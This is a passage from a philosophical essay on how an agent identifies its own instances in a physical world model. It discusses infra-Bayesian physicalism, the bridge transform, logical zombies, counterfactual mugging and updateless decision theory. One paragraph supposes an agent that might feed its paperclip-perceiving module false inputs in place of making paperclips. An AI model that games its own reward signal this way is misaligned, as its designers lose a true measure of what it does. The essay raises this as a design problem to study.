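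The requirement about actions doesn't make the answer unique either. Any system, even a rock, solves a decision problem in which observations carry no information about the hidden state and every action earns the same reward, provided we assign the same unchanging belief to all the system's states. The criterion still limits which systems solve a given interesting problem, but someone has to say which problems count. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) uses only a system's outward behaviour, not interpretation maps, so it can't use internal states to distinguish systems that behave alike.

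Oesterheld had himself proposed a way to find preferences in a physical world two years before he doubted that bridges have a general solution. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, wanted to state precisely the view that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. He uses cellular automata as world models, so that an agent is a pattern of cells over time. Given such a pattern a, Bayes' theorem assigns a probability to each utility function u that the agent might have:

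P(u | a) ∝ P(a | u) · P(u).

This requires a prior over utility functions and a way to calculate how likely the pattern is under each one. The pattern also has to be specified in advance, so the method doesn't help the agent find it. The result is a range of possible preferences, each with a probability. If two utility functions recommend the same choices in every situation, as u and 2u do, the agent's behaviour can never be evidence for one over the other. Oesterheld describes the method as a first step that isn't ready to apply.

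### Undecidable questions and questions without an answer

Even an agent with a settled criterion may be unable to apply it in every case. Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property. The only exceptions are properties shared by all computable functions or by none.

No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it sorts every list correctly. Given any program p, we can write a program q that first runs p and, if p ever stops, sorts its input by merge sort. If p runs forever, q never outputs anything, so q sorts every list correctly only when p stops. An algorithm that could tell whether q sorts correctly could therefore tell whether p stops, which would solve Turing's halting problem, and no algorithm can do that.

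No algorithm can decide in general whether a program ever begins a merge sort. Rice's theorem doesn't directly show this, because it concerns the functions that programs compute, not whether they use merge sort or insertion sort to compute them. The proof relies instead on the halting problem. For any program p that contains no merge sort, we can write a program q that runs p and then begins a merge sort. Since q begins its merge sort exactly when p stops, an algorithm that could detect the merge sort could also decide whether p stops, and no algorithm can do that for every p.

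There is still a fact about q, because p either stops or doesn't. If it stops, anyone who waits long enough will find out. The difficulty is that some programs run forever and no method identifies all of them. A machine with finitely many states and inputs doesn't have this problem, since we can in principle check everything it could do, as we can check all million pairs for the adder.

The AND/OR circuit is the reverse case. We can check all four combinations of inputs in a few seconds and still not know whether it computes AND or OR. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't explain why a claim of implementation stays open after a complete check of a finite machine.

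An agent can be 30% confident that p stops and use that number in its calculations, as it would for any other fact it doesn't know. It shouldn't treat the claim that high means 1 the same way if nothing about the circuit makes that claim true or false, because then there is no fact to be uncertain about.

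## Does infra-Bayesian physicalism supply a general rule?

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, 2021) gives a rule for when a world runs a program. Roughly, it does if the world's physical state depends on the program's output. An agent that doesn't know the output can ask whether the physical world would have to be different if the output were different. Kosoy had earlier defined two "physicalist" scores for agents, one in the style of EDT and one in the style of CDT, but both depended on an extra parameter.

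Kosoy and Appel are motivated partly by a problem with how Cartesian agents judge simplicity. Suppose somebody throws a towel over an AI's camera. If the AI states its hypotheses in terms of pixels, it needs only a few extra bits to add that the laws of physics change whenever every pixel is black, so it has to take this possibility fairly seriously. The same hypothesis would be very long if stated in terms of particles, because it would have to describe the camera. Kosoy and Appel therefore want hypotheses that describe the world without reference to the agent, and a procedure the agent can use to look for its own program in them.

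### Beliefs about physics and programs

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses can't describe the world completely. This includes any agent inside the world, since it can't contain a full model of something larger than itself. An infra-Bayesian agent represents its beliefs as sets of probability distributions instead of a single distribution.

In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy describes an agent that sees one bit a day. It has some hypotheses about the bits on even days but knows nothing about those on odd days. If it wrongly assumes that each odd-day bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, this can prevent it from learning the pattern on even days. An infra-Bayesian agent can instead have Knightian uncertainty about the odd days, meaning that it assigns no probabilities to their bits. It uses a set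 that contains every distribution for the odd days and judges each policy by its worst expected result over that set.

The sets can also contain contributions, which are like probability distributions except that their total can be less than 1. If a contribution is in the set, so is every smaller one.

A physicalist hypothesis, Θ, is a set of contributions over pairs (y, x), where y assigns an output to every program and x is the physical state, which can be a whole history of the universe. Γ is the set of all such assignments y, most of which are mathematically false. Some, for example, assign the output 42 to a program that multiplies 7 by 9. Θ might allow the pair "the program outputs 63, and the calculator shows 63" but not "the program outputs 42, and the calculator shows 63".

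Some programs never stop and so have no output. Γ still assigns them outputs, which is harmless because no observation could contradict those outputs.

### The bridge transform

The bridge transform turns Θ into a set of contributions over triples (y, α, x). The new item, α, is a set of assignments that the physical state doesn't distinguish. If every assignment in α gives a program the same output, the program is running. A contribution belongs to the transform if it meets two conditions:

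1. It gives positive probability only to triples in which α contains y.
2. Take any function s from Γ to Γ. Replace each y by s(y), discard the triples in which s(y) is not in α, and then ignore α. The result must be a contribution in Θ.

The second condition means that we can swap the outputs for any others in α, and the hypothesis still allows the same physical state. The swap resembles an interchange intervention, but we change a program's output instead of part of a machine.

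The smallest example has one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp. In one world the lamp is lit if the output is 1 and dark if it is 0. In the other it is dark either way. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about the output. Applying the two conditions to each possible triple gives:

| Output, α, lamp | If the lamp follows the program | If the lamp is always dark |
|---|---|---|
| 0, {0}, dark | allowed | allowed |
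| 0, {0, 1}, dark | excluded | allowed |
| 1, {1}, dark | excluded | allowed |
| 1, {0, 1}, dark | excluded | allowed |
| 1, {1}, lit | allowed | excluded |
| 0 or 1, {0, 1}, lit | excluded | excluded |

In the second row, swapping the output from 0 to 1 gives the pair (1, dark), which is impossible if the lamp follows the program. If the lamp does follow the program, α has only one member in every remaining triple, so the program must be running. If the lamp is always dark, α can be {0, 1}, which means the program isn't running, but α can also be {0} or {1}, so the program might be running.

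There are intermediate cases too. Suppose the lamp is lit with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.3 if it is 0. Kosoy and Appel prove that the highest probability that the program isn't running is 1 − d, where d is the total variation distance between the two distributions. Here d is

½(|0.9 − 0.3| + |0.1 − 0.7|) = 0.6,

so the program is running with a probability of at least 0.6.

The method needs Knightian uncertainty. Suppose the hypothesis gave each output a probability of exactly one half. Replacing every 0 with a 1 would then raise the probability of 1 to 100%, which would contradict the hypothesis even if the lamp is always dark. Kosoy says that if hypotheses were single probability distributions, the transform would count more or less every program as always running.

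### What this means for a rock

Putnam's construction relabels the rock's states to fit whatever run of a program we choose. If the program had output something else, we would have to change the labels, but the rock would have gone through the same states. The rock is therefore like the lamp that is always dark, and we don't have to conclude that it runs the program. This answer doesn't require separate regions, natural groupings or a limit on the length of the map.

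But the transform doesn't establish that the rock isn't running the program. Kosoy and Appel want the agent to be able to rule out possibilities by moving to a more detailed description, for example from tennis balls to atoms. The atoms might depend on a program that the tennis balls don't. If the agent had ruled that program out under the first description, it would have to bring it back under the second. The transform avoids this by never ruling a program out.

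### How the agent finds itself

The agent knows its own source code, G, which takes a history of actions and observations and returns the next action. A world in which G is running on a particular history contains an agent that has lived through that history.

Suppose the agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It considers what G would do on seeing one. If the physical world would differ depending on which hand G raised in response, the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. This links o to w without a separate list of sensors and wires.

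The agent chooses a policy for all possible histories in advance, instead of updating its probabilities in the usual way. It finds the worst expected loss for each policy and takes the policy for which this is lowest. A world of only rocks then has no influence on its choice, because the worst case there is that nothing the agent cares about is running, whatever the policy. In Oesterheld's example, the two worlds without agents would have no influence for this reason, rather than because their probability falls to 0.

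Kosoy and Appel add a condition about memory. Somebody could run G on a history that never happened, giving it false memories. If the agent had to account for such cases when choosing its policy, it could never trust its memory enough to learn anything. So the agent takes responsibility for what G does on a history only if the world also runs G on every earlier part of that history, and G would have taken the remembered actions. They call this definition tentative.

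### What the agent can want

Kosoy and Appel define the agent's losses over pairs (y, α), so the losses depend only on which programs are running and what those programs output. Losses over physical states would be harder to define, because each hypothesis has its own kind of state. An agent that wanted paperclips would need a rule for finding them among quantum fields, which would bring back the problem of bridges. Under Kosoy and Appel's definition, the agent instead wants the world to run a computation that simulates physical objects, including many paperclips. As Kosoy tells Filan, such an agent does not distinguish a thing from a simulation of it.

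This leads to the monotonicity principle, the strangest part of the theory. An agent behaves as if running more programs could never make things worse. Suppose it assigns a loss of 10 to a world that runs a program of somebody suffering, and 0 to a world that doesn't. If the world depends on the program's output, the loss is 10. If the world doesn't, the program might still be running, so the worst-case loss is also 10 and the agent has no reason to prevent the suffering.

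In one of Kosoy's examples, a selfish agent can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. Its loss must be highest if it has neither experience and lowest if it has both, however unpleasant it finds green rooms. Death is therefore the worst possible outcome for a selfish agent. For any infra-Bayesian physicalist agent, selfish or not, nothing is worse than the destruction of the universe, and adding a separate world can never be bad.

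Human preferences don't seem to be like this. Kosoy and Appel think it most plausible that humans are not perfect physicalists. They also consider the possibilities that the formalism is wrong, that agents can never be certain death is the end, and that we should accept the principle.

*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* argues that the trouble comes from worst-case reasoning. An agent might be able to get a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing him for a hundred years. The agent assumes the worst about everything it can't observe, so it assumes that the insides of quarks already contain vast numbers of identical tortured people. If each extra copy of the same suffering matters less than the one before, one more hardly matters. The agent makes no such assumption about ice creams, so it accepts the trade. A reply to the post points out that this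 argument requires uncertainty that allows anything to be running somewhere. Infra-Bayesian physicalism assumes such uncertainty, but infra-Bayesianism in general does not.

### A transform that can rule programs out

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) replaces the original transform with a "conservative" one, which keeps the contributions in which α is as large as the hypothesis allows, then adds only what is needed to make the result a consistent set of beliefs. In effect, a program counts as running only if something in the hypothesis requires it to be.

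The two transforms agree for the lamp that follows the program. For the lamp that is always dark, the conservative transform keeps only the triples in which α is {0, 1}, so the program definitely isn't running. The same is true of a rock that doesn't depend on the program. The agent can now prefer that a program not run, which removes the monotonicity principle.

The revision gives up one of the properties that Kosoy and Appel wanted. Adding information to a hypothesis never adds possibilities to the result under the original transform, but it can under the conservative one. If the agent knows nothing about the program's output, the conservative transform implies that the program isn't running. If the agent then learns only that the output is 1, the transform implies that the program is running.

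### Copies, faults and unfamiliar physics

The theory does well on several requirements for a general solution. It doesn't require counting copies, because it considers only whether a program runs somewhere. Kosoy concludes from puzzles like Bostrom's divided computer that there is no such thing as the number of copies. The transform also doesn't specify where a program is running, so we don't have to decide whether an agent's instantiation includes its camera.

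The drawback is that observations stop being useful evidence in a universe big enough to contain every possible human experience, as Bostrom's argument about measurements showed. Kosoy and Appel say that hypotheses with so many different copies typically have little influence on the agent's policy, because everything happens whatever the agent does. The agent would then act as if it didn't live in such a universe, even if it did.

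Infra-Bayesian physicalism handles faulty copies more easily than Chalmers's conditions do. In One Button Per World, cutting a wire that the second agent never uses doesn't change whether the world depends on what G does after seeing the button. If the second agent is unreliable, the distance d gives a minimum probability that world 2 runs G on that history. For example, if the agent would press with probability 0.95 when G outputs "press" and 0.05 when G outputs "don't press", d is 0.9, so the probability is at least 0.9.

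The rule places almost no conditions on physics. The possible physical states can form any finite set, such as the possible histories of a cellular automaton, and Kosoy and Appel expect to extend the theory to infinite sets. Quantum mechanics is a harder test because it doesn't describe the world with a probability distribution over ordinary states. Kosoy's approach applies the Born rule, the standard formula for the probabilities of measurement results, to each measurable quantity separately and leaves Knightian uncertainty about how the results are correlated.

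In 2022 Kosoy told Filan that she had sketched a proof that this reproduces the usual predictions, with only one branch of the world except in unusual experiments. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* finds weaker agreement in a simplified model. The probability that the agent doesn't make some observation can differ from its probability in the Copenhagen interpretation, where each measurement has a single result. The world can also run the agent on two incompatible histories, so the model is a form of the many-worlds interpretation. But the highest probability that the agent doesn't make an observation is close to 1 if the observation is very unlikely under the Born rule, and close to 0 if it is very likely.

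Whether an agent could use the theory depends on its prior. With an analogue of Solomonoff's prior, the best policy is uncomputable, as it is for AIXI. The best policy might be computable with simpler priors, but the transform can be enormous. Ten programs with one-bit outputs give Γ 1,024 members, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ (about 10³⁰⁸) possible sets α, and an agent would need a way to avoid listing them all.

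### How much depends on the encoding?

Renaming a program's outputs makes no difference. A lamp that is lit when the output is 0 depends on the program as much as one that is lit when the output is 1. MacAskill's two calculators therefore both run the program that adds 2 and 3, whatever the minus sign means.

The theory also doesn't distinguish programs that are equivalent under the hypothesis. If insertion sort and merge sort always give the same answer, a world that depends on one program's answer also depends on the other's, so both programs count as running. So you and an agent with a different instruction set can run the same program. But the theory also ignores the internal differences that Oesterheld thought a bridge should respect.

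"Running" has a broad meaning here. According to *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a world where somebody has arranged 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid has computed 7 × 9. By the same reasoning, a world runs G if a predictor in it fills a box according to what G would do, even if the predictor never simulates G step by step.

Whether a program counts as running can depend on which programs Γ includes. Suppose the lamp is lit when exactly one of two programs, P and Q, outputs 1. If Γ includes both, a lit lamp leaves two possibilities, (0, 1) and (1, 0), so it carries information about the pair without determining either output. If we leave Q out of Γ and treat its output as part of the physical state, that state determines P's output, so P is running. If we ignore Q and don't know its output, the lamp gives us no information about P. The same question could arise for an encrypted agent,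 with the key in place of Q.

### The world or the hypothesis?

Kosoy and Appel ask whether there is an objective fact about which programs a world runs. Under their definition, anything that is mathematically certain under the hypothesis counts as determined by the physical world, which is a reason to doubt that there is such a fact. Kosoy says that if you ask whether the universe is running 2 + 2, the answer is always yes.

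In reply, Kosoy and Appel suggest that if an agent has learned that 2 + 2 = 4, that knowledge is stored in the agent's brain or hardware, so the physical world does depend on the answer. Another agent who knew this would have to agree. But this seems less convincing for a world of only rocks, where nobody has learned anything. A hypothesis about that world can still treat 2 + 2 = 4 as certain, and then the computation 2 + 2 counts as running there. They leave objectivity as an open problem and hope for theorems about when physicalist agents must agree.

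How an agent organises its uncertainty also matters. Suppose it gives equal weight to two hypotheses, one in which the lamp is lit only if the program outputs 1 and one in which it is lit only if the program outputs 0. Under either hypothesis, the lamp depends on the program. If the agent merges the two into one hypothesis, the lamp has a 50% chance of being lit whatever the output, so the program needn't be running. Kosoy and Appel avoid this by applying the transform to each hypothesis before combining the results. This works, but the agent has to decide what counts as one hypothesis.

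The bigger difficulty is getting from a bare world model to Θ. The laws and starting arrangement of Cai's grid determine everything that happens in it, which would include what Cai does if the grid contained Cai. For us to find Cai, Θ has to specify how the grid would have been different if Cai's program had output something that, mathematically, it doesn't output. The laws don't cover this case. If Θ included every mathematical truth, Γ would have only one possible member left, and every program would count as running in every world. If Θ included no connection between Cai's program and the grid, the conservative transform would not find Cai.

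When Filan asked how much work it takes to specify these connections, Kosoy answered that the agent starts with a simplicity prior that allows any connection or none, and that evidence narrows them down. An agent can learn this way that a nearby lamp depends on a program. But the agent in world 1 of One Button Per World never gets evidence about world 2, so its belief about whether world 2 depends on its actions has to come from its prior. Kosoy and Appel have not yet specified a natural simplicity prior for physicalist hypotheses.

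The transform isn't settled either. Kosoy and Appel justify their definition mainly by its "pleasing mathematical properties". *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* questions the requirement to consider every function s, because most such functions don't take into account that members of Γ assign outputs to programs. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* proposes looking for a list of properties that only one transform could satisfy. Until somebody finds such a list, an agent's designers have to choose between two transforms that disagree about a lamp that is always dark.

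## Can an agent make decisions without a bridge?

An agent using infra-Bayesian physicalism searches the world for its own program. An agent might be able to choose well without finding itself, as long as it knows which events are correlated with its choice. Oesterheld's correlation criterion, which compares a process's results with a program's output, is a step toward this.

It ignores the difference between insertion sort and merge sort. Given the list 3, 1, 2, insertion sort first puts 3 and 1 in order and then inserts the 2. Merge sort might set the 3 aside, put 1 and 2 in order, and then combine the parts. Both return 1, 2, 3, but their partial results are different.

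A single number also doesn't capture how a machine depends on you. Suppose one machine always presses a button when you do, and presses it half the time when you don't. A second machine presses it half the time when you do, and never when you don't. If you press half the time, both machines have a correlation of about 0.58 with you, but only the first is certain to press when you do. It isn't clear how to convert either pattern into a probability that the machine is running your program.

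Correlation also depends on what someone knows. A program without inputs or randomness always gives the same output, so its output correlates with other things only for someone who hasn't yet worked out what it is.

Later in 2017, Oesterheld's *A behaviorist approach to building phenomenological bridges* proposed identifying instances of an agent by what they do. Anyone who accepts that standard can dismiss the sorting objection, because a difference that never affects behaviour doesn't count. But a behaviourist still has to say which physical events are the behaviour, because if we can label a rock's states however we like, we can label some of them "presses the button".

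### Logical zombies

In 2017, Oesterheld proposed an alternative to bridges that uses correlation without specifying what counts as a copy. An agent using EDT needs to know whether each world contains it, so he stipulates that every world does. He adds to each world model an extra entity that represents the agent and has no causal contact with the rest of that world. The agent then reasons as if it were certain to be this entity.

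Oesterheld calls the entity a logical zombie, borrowing the term from Benja Fallenstein, who introduced it for a different purpose. Fallenstein adapted it from the philosophical zombie, a body that behaves exactly like a person but isn't conscious. A logical zombie is an observer in a program that someone could run but nobody does. Oesterheld uses logical zombies only as a convenient fiction and doesn't claim they exist.

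Let Z be what the zombie does on observing o. In symbols, the proposal comes to something like this:

choose the action a that maximises Σ P(w | Z = a) · U(w).

The sum covers every world model, including those where nobody observes o, so a world containing only rocks keeps its prior probability. But nothing in that world depends on the zombie's choice, so it adds the same amount to the total for every action and can't affect which one is best.

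Relabelling a rock, as Putnam does, makes no difference either, because the world has the same value whatever the labels.

The agent also doesn't have to count its copies, since each world has exactly one zombie. A world with many agents who closely follow the zombie's choice still matters more, because the choice has more effects there.

In One Button Per Agent, the zombie refrains because if it presses, both agents probably press. In One Button Per World, the zombie can't rule out either world, and if both agents follow its choice, pressing has an expected value of (1 − 50)/2 = −24.5, so it refrains again. The zombie reaches both decisions without asking whether the second agent is an instantiation of it.

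### Counterfactual mugging

Counterfactual mugging shows the same difference with money. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000 only if it predicts you would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor is asking for the $100.

Before the toss, being someone who pays was worth ($10,000 − $100)/2 = $4,950 on average, even though paying after the toss seems to be a pure loss. A zombie agent pays because the zombie also exists in the heads world, where its paying is correlated with a favourable prediction.

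What an ordinary EDT agent does can depend on its bridge. Suppose that the predictor makes its prediction by simulating you being asked for the money, and runs the simulation only after heads. If the simulation counts as you, then you might be the simulation, and paying might be what earns the $10,000. Let q be your credence that it counts. By the reasoning used for One Button Per World, paying is worth

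(10,000q − 100)/(1 + q),

which is positive when q is above 1%.

| Problem | EDT, if the other agent or simulation counts as you | EDT, if it doesn't | Zombie agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Button Per Agent | don't press | don't press | don't press |
| One Button Per World | don't press | press | don't press |
| Counterfactual mugging | pay | refuse | pay |

A commenter on Oesterheld's post cites Stuart Armstrong's point that it shouldn't matter whether the predictor simulates you, in which case you might be the simulation, or predicts you in some other way. The method makes no difference to a zombie agent, which considers only how well the prediction matches its choice.

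### Giving up a safe gain

This hurts the zombie agent in One Button Per World. Oesterheld says it never presses the button, even if the second world very obviously contains no implementation of the agent. An EDT agent in the same position would press the button and gain 1.

"Never" is slightly too strong. Let r be the increase in the probability that the second agent presses if the zombie presses rather than refrains. If the first agent follows the zombie exactly, pressing rather than refraining is worth (1 − 50r)/2, so the zombie agent should press when r is below 1/50. But r can exceed 1/50 even when the second agent is plainly different from you. Suppose the second agent is a clerk with her own methods, who presses 60% of the time if you would press and 40% of the time if you wouldn't. Then r is 0.2 and pressing is worth −4.5, so the zombie agent refrains and gives up a safe gain because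 of a clerk in a world that isn't actual.

Oesterheld stresses that this happens because the agent never uses its own existence as evidence about which world is real, not because it holds an exotic ethical view or cares about unreal worlds.

Refusing to update on evidence can help in other cases. Another commenter described a homeowner who has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who knows the truth writes to her, explaining that he sends the letter only if either the rumour is false and she will pay him $1,000 on reading it, or the rumour is true and she won't pay. An EDT agent who receives the letter pays, since paying is conclusive evidence that she has no termites. An agent that doesn't update on the letter refuses, because being someone who pays doesn't prevent termites and costs $1,000 whenever the house is sound.

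Oesterheld answers that an EDT agent would also refuse if it could commit before the letter came. He thinks this is the best justification for ignoring evidence in general. This justification doesn't seem to extend to evidence of one's own existence, because nobody can commit to anything before existing. An agent's designers could have made the commitment for it, but designers who knew they lived in world 1 would have wanted it to press.

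He is undecided about the proposal. He thinks it gets anthropics right without any extra principle, but admits that one could call it "a very wrong approach" to bridges, since it maps the agent's algorithm onto fictions instead of real processes. He wonders whether it would be more reasonable to keep EDT and count as you anything that could potentially be you. That would give the same answer as the proposal in One Button Per World, but the agent would need a rule for which things could potentially be itself.

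### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai replied to Oesterheld that updateless decision theory (UDT), which he had helped to develop, already dealt with naturalized induction in this way. A UDT agent doesn't revise its probabilities for world models when it observes something. It chooses the mapping from inputs to outputs that would be best for its program to have, and applies that mapping to whatever input it receives.

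A commenter under Bensinger's first post explained how this could do without bridge hypotheses. Suppose that the world is a cellular automaton containing a computer that runs the agent. The agent doesn't know what a transistor is, but it has an exact copy of its own source code, which a program can contain by the same trick that lets some programs print themselves. It then tries to prove theorems of the form

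"if my program has the mapping π, then the world behaves in way X".

To prove a statement about the automaton, the agent may have to notice that certain events in the automaton can serve as its inputs and outputs. It finds the transistors in the course of the proof. It may also find several copies of itself and plan what each should do with a different input.

In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, Bensinger (2014) agrees that UDT removes the need for bridge hypotheses because it has no hypotheses that evidence can revise. He says he doesn't understand UDT well enough to judge whether this solves the problem.

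Dai asked what zombies add to UDT, which he regards as simpler. He also prefers the evidential version, which replaces the action an EDT agent chooses with the fact that "this source code implements this policy". Oesterheld replied that he didn't know of a full formal specification of UDT, since it relies on an unspecified "mathematical intuition module" to determine what would follow from each choice. He said his own theory seemed easy to specify, "assuming a solution to naturalized induction". This is a surprising condition for a theory meant to avoid that problem. Perhaps he means only that the agent needs probabilities for world models, which the zombies don't supply.

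He says that his theory also doesn't compare whole policies explicitly, and that it isn't updateless about mathematics, so it learns from the results of calculations. He came to it because he was trying to avoid bridges, whereas he thinks other people abandoned EDT mainly because of cases like the parasite and the kitten.

The commenter who explained UDT also found a serious difficulty in it. To value each world, the agent has to recognise things like paperclips at the lowest level of physics, but people know only how paperclips look to them. Oesterheld's formula also requires a value for each world, since it includes U(w). Kosoy and Appel avoided the need to recognise such things in physics by defining losses over programs.

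Somebody suggested defining value by the output of a module that perceives paperclips, with a large penalty for tampering with the module. The commenter replied that UDT would then need a mathematical account of how agents get their perceptions, including what to expect if the module gets copied whenever it wins a lottery. The agent might also still feed the module false inputs instead of making paperclips. He and others had tried and failed to define a version of UDT that values perceptions directly. So an agent that needs no bridge in its beliefs would still need a similar one in its goals.

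### Why CDT needs to find itself

CDT can't use zombies, because a zombie has no physical effect on anything, and a CDT agent that believed it was one would be indifferent between all its actions. Oesterheld makes the general point that a CDT agent exerts no control through correlation. To control what a physical system does, the agent has to believe that it might be that system, which requires a bridge.

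A causal theorist could instead change the meaning of "cause" so that the zombie "logically causes" the choices of its physical instantiations. In 2017, Oesterheld's understanding was that most people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where much of this work began, preferred this kind of theory. But we then have to specify which physical events the zombie logically causes, and if these are the choices of its instantiations, we still have to find the instantiations.

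### Does the bridge come back?

Logical decision theories, such as UDT and functional decision theory, still need an account of what depends on your algorithm's output. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* mentions an election won by 8,003 votes to 8,000, in which no single vote changed the outcome. If you voted for the winner and your decision also settles those of two other supporters, staying at home produces a tie. If it settles those of three others, your side loses. The value of voting therefore depends on how many people reason as you do, even though none of them is an exact copy of you.

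*Logical Correlation* considers another algorithm that gives the same output as yours for very different reasons. A slight change in its input would make it do something else, so intuitively you have little control over it. A commenter in the discussion *I want to review FDT; are my criticisms legitimate?* holds that a decision theory should recognise when two algorithms are functionally equivalent, even if they work differently. These views are compatible because two algorithms can give the same output for one input without doing so for every input. Merge sort and insertion sort give the same output for every list, so it seems right to treat them alike when making a decision.

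An agent with limited time might still miss the connection. It may be able to prove some things about a world that runs its own source code but be unable to prove the same things about a world that runs a different program with the same outputs.

A harder problem is to say what it means for something to depend on your program. As in infra-Bayesian physicalism, you have to suppose that your program has outputs that, mathematically, it doesn't have. Suppose one description of the world runs your program to determine when a certain button moves, while another contains a finished list of the button's movements, and both produce the same history down to the last atom. If your program had chosen differently, the first would give a different history, but the second would seem to give the same one. Whether the button depends on you would then be determined by how the world is described. A preference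 for short descriptions would usually favour the first, but it brings back the question of which language to measure length in.

Theorems don't remove the difficulty, because a false supposition implies everything in ordinary logic. Suppose an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and has proved that it will take the five. "If I take the ten, I get nothing" is then trivially true. An agent that relied on this would take the five, making the proof's conclusion true. Oesterheld lists this 5-and-10 problem among those his theory may inherit from EDT. Conditional probabilities don't help an agent that is certain it will take the five, because nothing follows from conditioning on an event of probability 0.

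In the discussion of Bensinger's work, one defender of UDT responded to the charge that it assumes a boundary between the agent and the world. The defender described a UDT agent with a preprocessor that turns sensory data into a digital format. UDT computes the best mapping, applies it to the data, and sends the result to the motors. The defender asked why anyone needs a theory for agents without such a boundary. The reply was that somebody might add a new sensor. The old mapping would have no entry for the new sensor's data, so the agent would have to design a successor that does, and nobody had worked out how an agent that reasons by proof could fully trust a successor like itself.

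Both sides are partly right. Most real machines have a designer who knows the hardware and can connect the preprocessor by hand. Finding the agent in unfamiliar worlds then means working out what varies with a known program. This is easier than building a bridge in one respect, because it requires knowing only whether the events the agent cares about would differ, and not the answer to MacAskill's question about whether two calculators run the same algorithm.

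But the decision in One Button Per World still depends on a number that no measurement in world 1 can provide. For an EDT agent it was q, the credence that the second agent counts as you. For the zombie agent it is r, the strength of the connection between its choice and the second agent's, and the break-even point is the same. The zombie agent can at least investigate r by running a model of the second agent in many situations and comparing the model's choices with its own. But it has to decide which situations are relevant, and agreement in those doesn't settle what the second agent would do if the zombie's program had a different mapping. So the doubt about bridges remains in a smaller form, as doubt about r.

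### Is decision theory itself relative?

One commenter inferred that no decision theory is objectively correct, because there may be no fact about whether agents exist. The commenter expected the reply that decision theory is just something people want to do, but Oesterheld instead compared decision theories with axioms and priors. One could try to justify a prior with a prior over priors, but he thinks such a chain has to end somewhere.

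The commenter agreed, but thought that a starting point can still be true or false, and gave a prior and a goal as examples. The prior was that three possibilities each have a probability of 1/3 if there is no reason to favour any of them. The goal was to continue existing, which the commenter considered objective because everything that exists tends to go on existing.

Neither example helps with bridges. The prior depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If they are "the second agent counts as me" and "it doesn't", q is 1/2 and you shouldn't press the button. If they are a hundred different bridges, only one of which counts the second agent as you, q is 1/100 and you should. The goal has a different problem, which is that an agent's tendency to persist doesn't give it a reason to want to persist. Even an agent that did want to persist would need a bridge to know which future processes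 counted as its persisting.

The commenter's first inference also doesn't follow. EDT could be the correct standard for choosing even if some of the probabilities it needs have no correct value. It wouldn't determine a choice in those cases, but that wouldn't make it one standard among many. And a theory that relies on correlations doesn't require there to be a fact about whether agents exist.

Relativism is harder to avoid when deciding whether to update on one's own existence. Suppose again that the second agent is not an instantiation of you but tends to choose as you do. In world 1, an agent that presses always ends up with more than an agent that refuses, but refusing does better on average across both worlds. An EDT agent judges its choice from inside the one world that could contain it, while a zombie agent judges from outside both. Each comes out ahead on one of these calculations,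 but neither calculation shows which standpoint to take.
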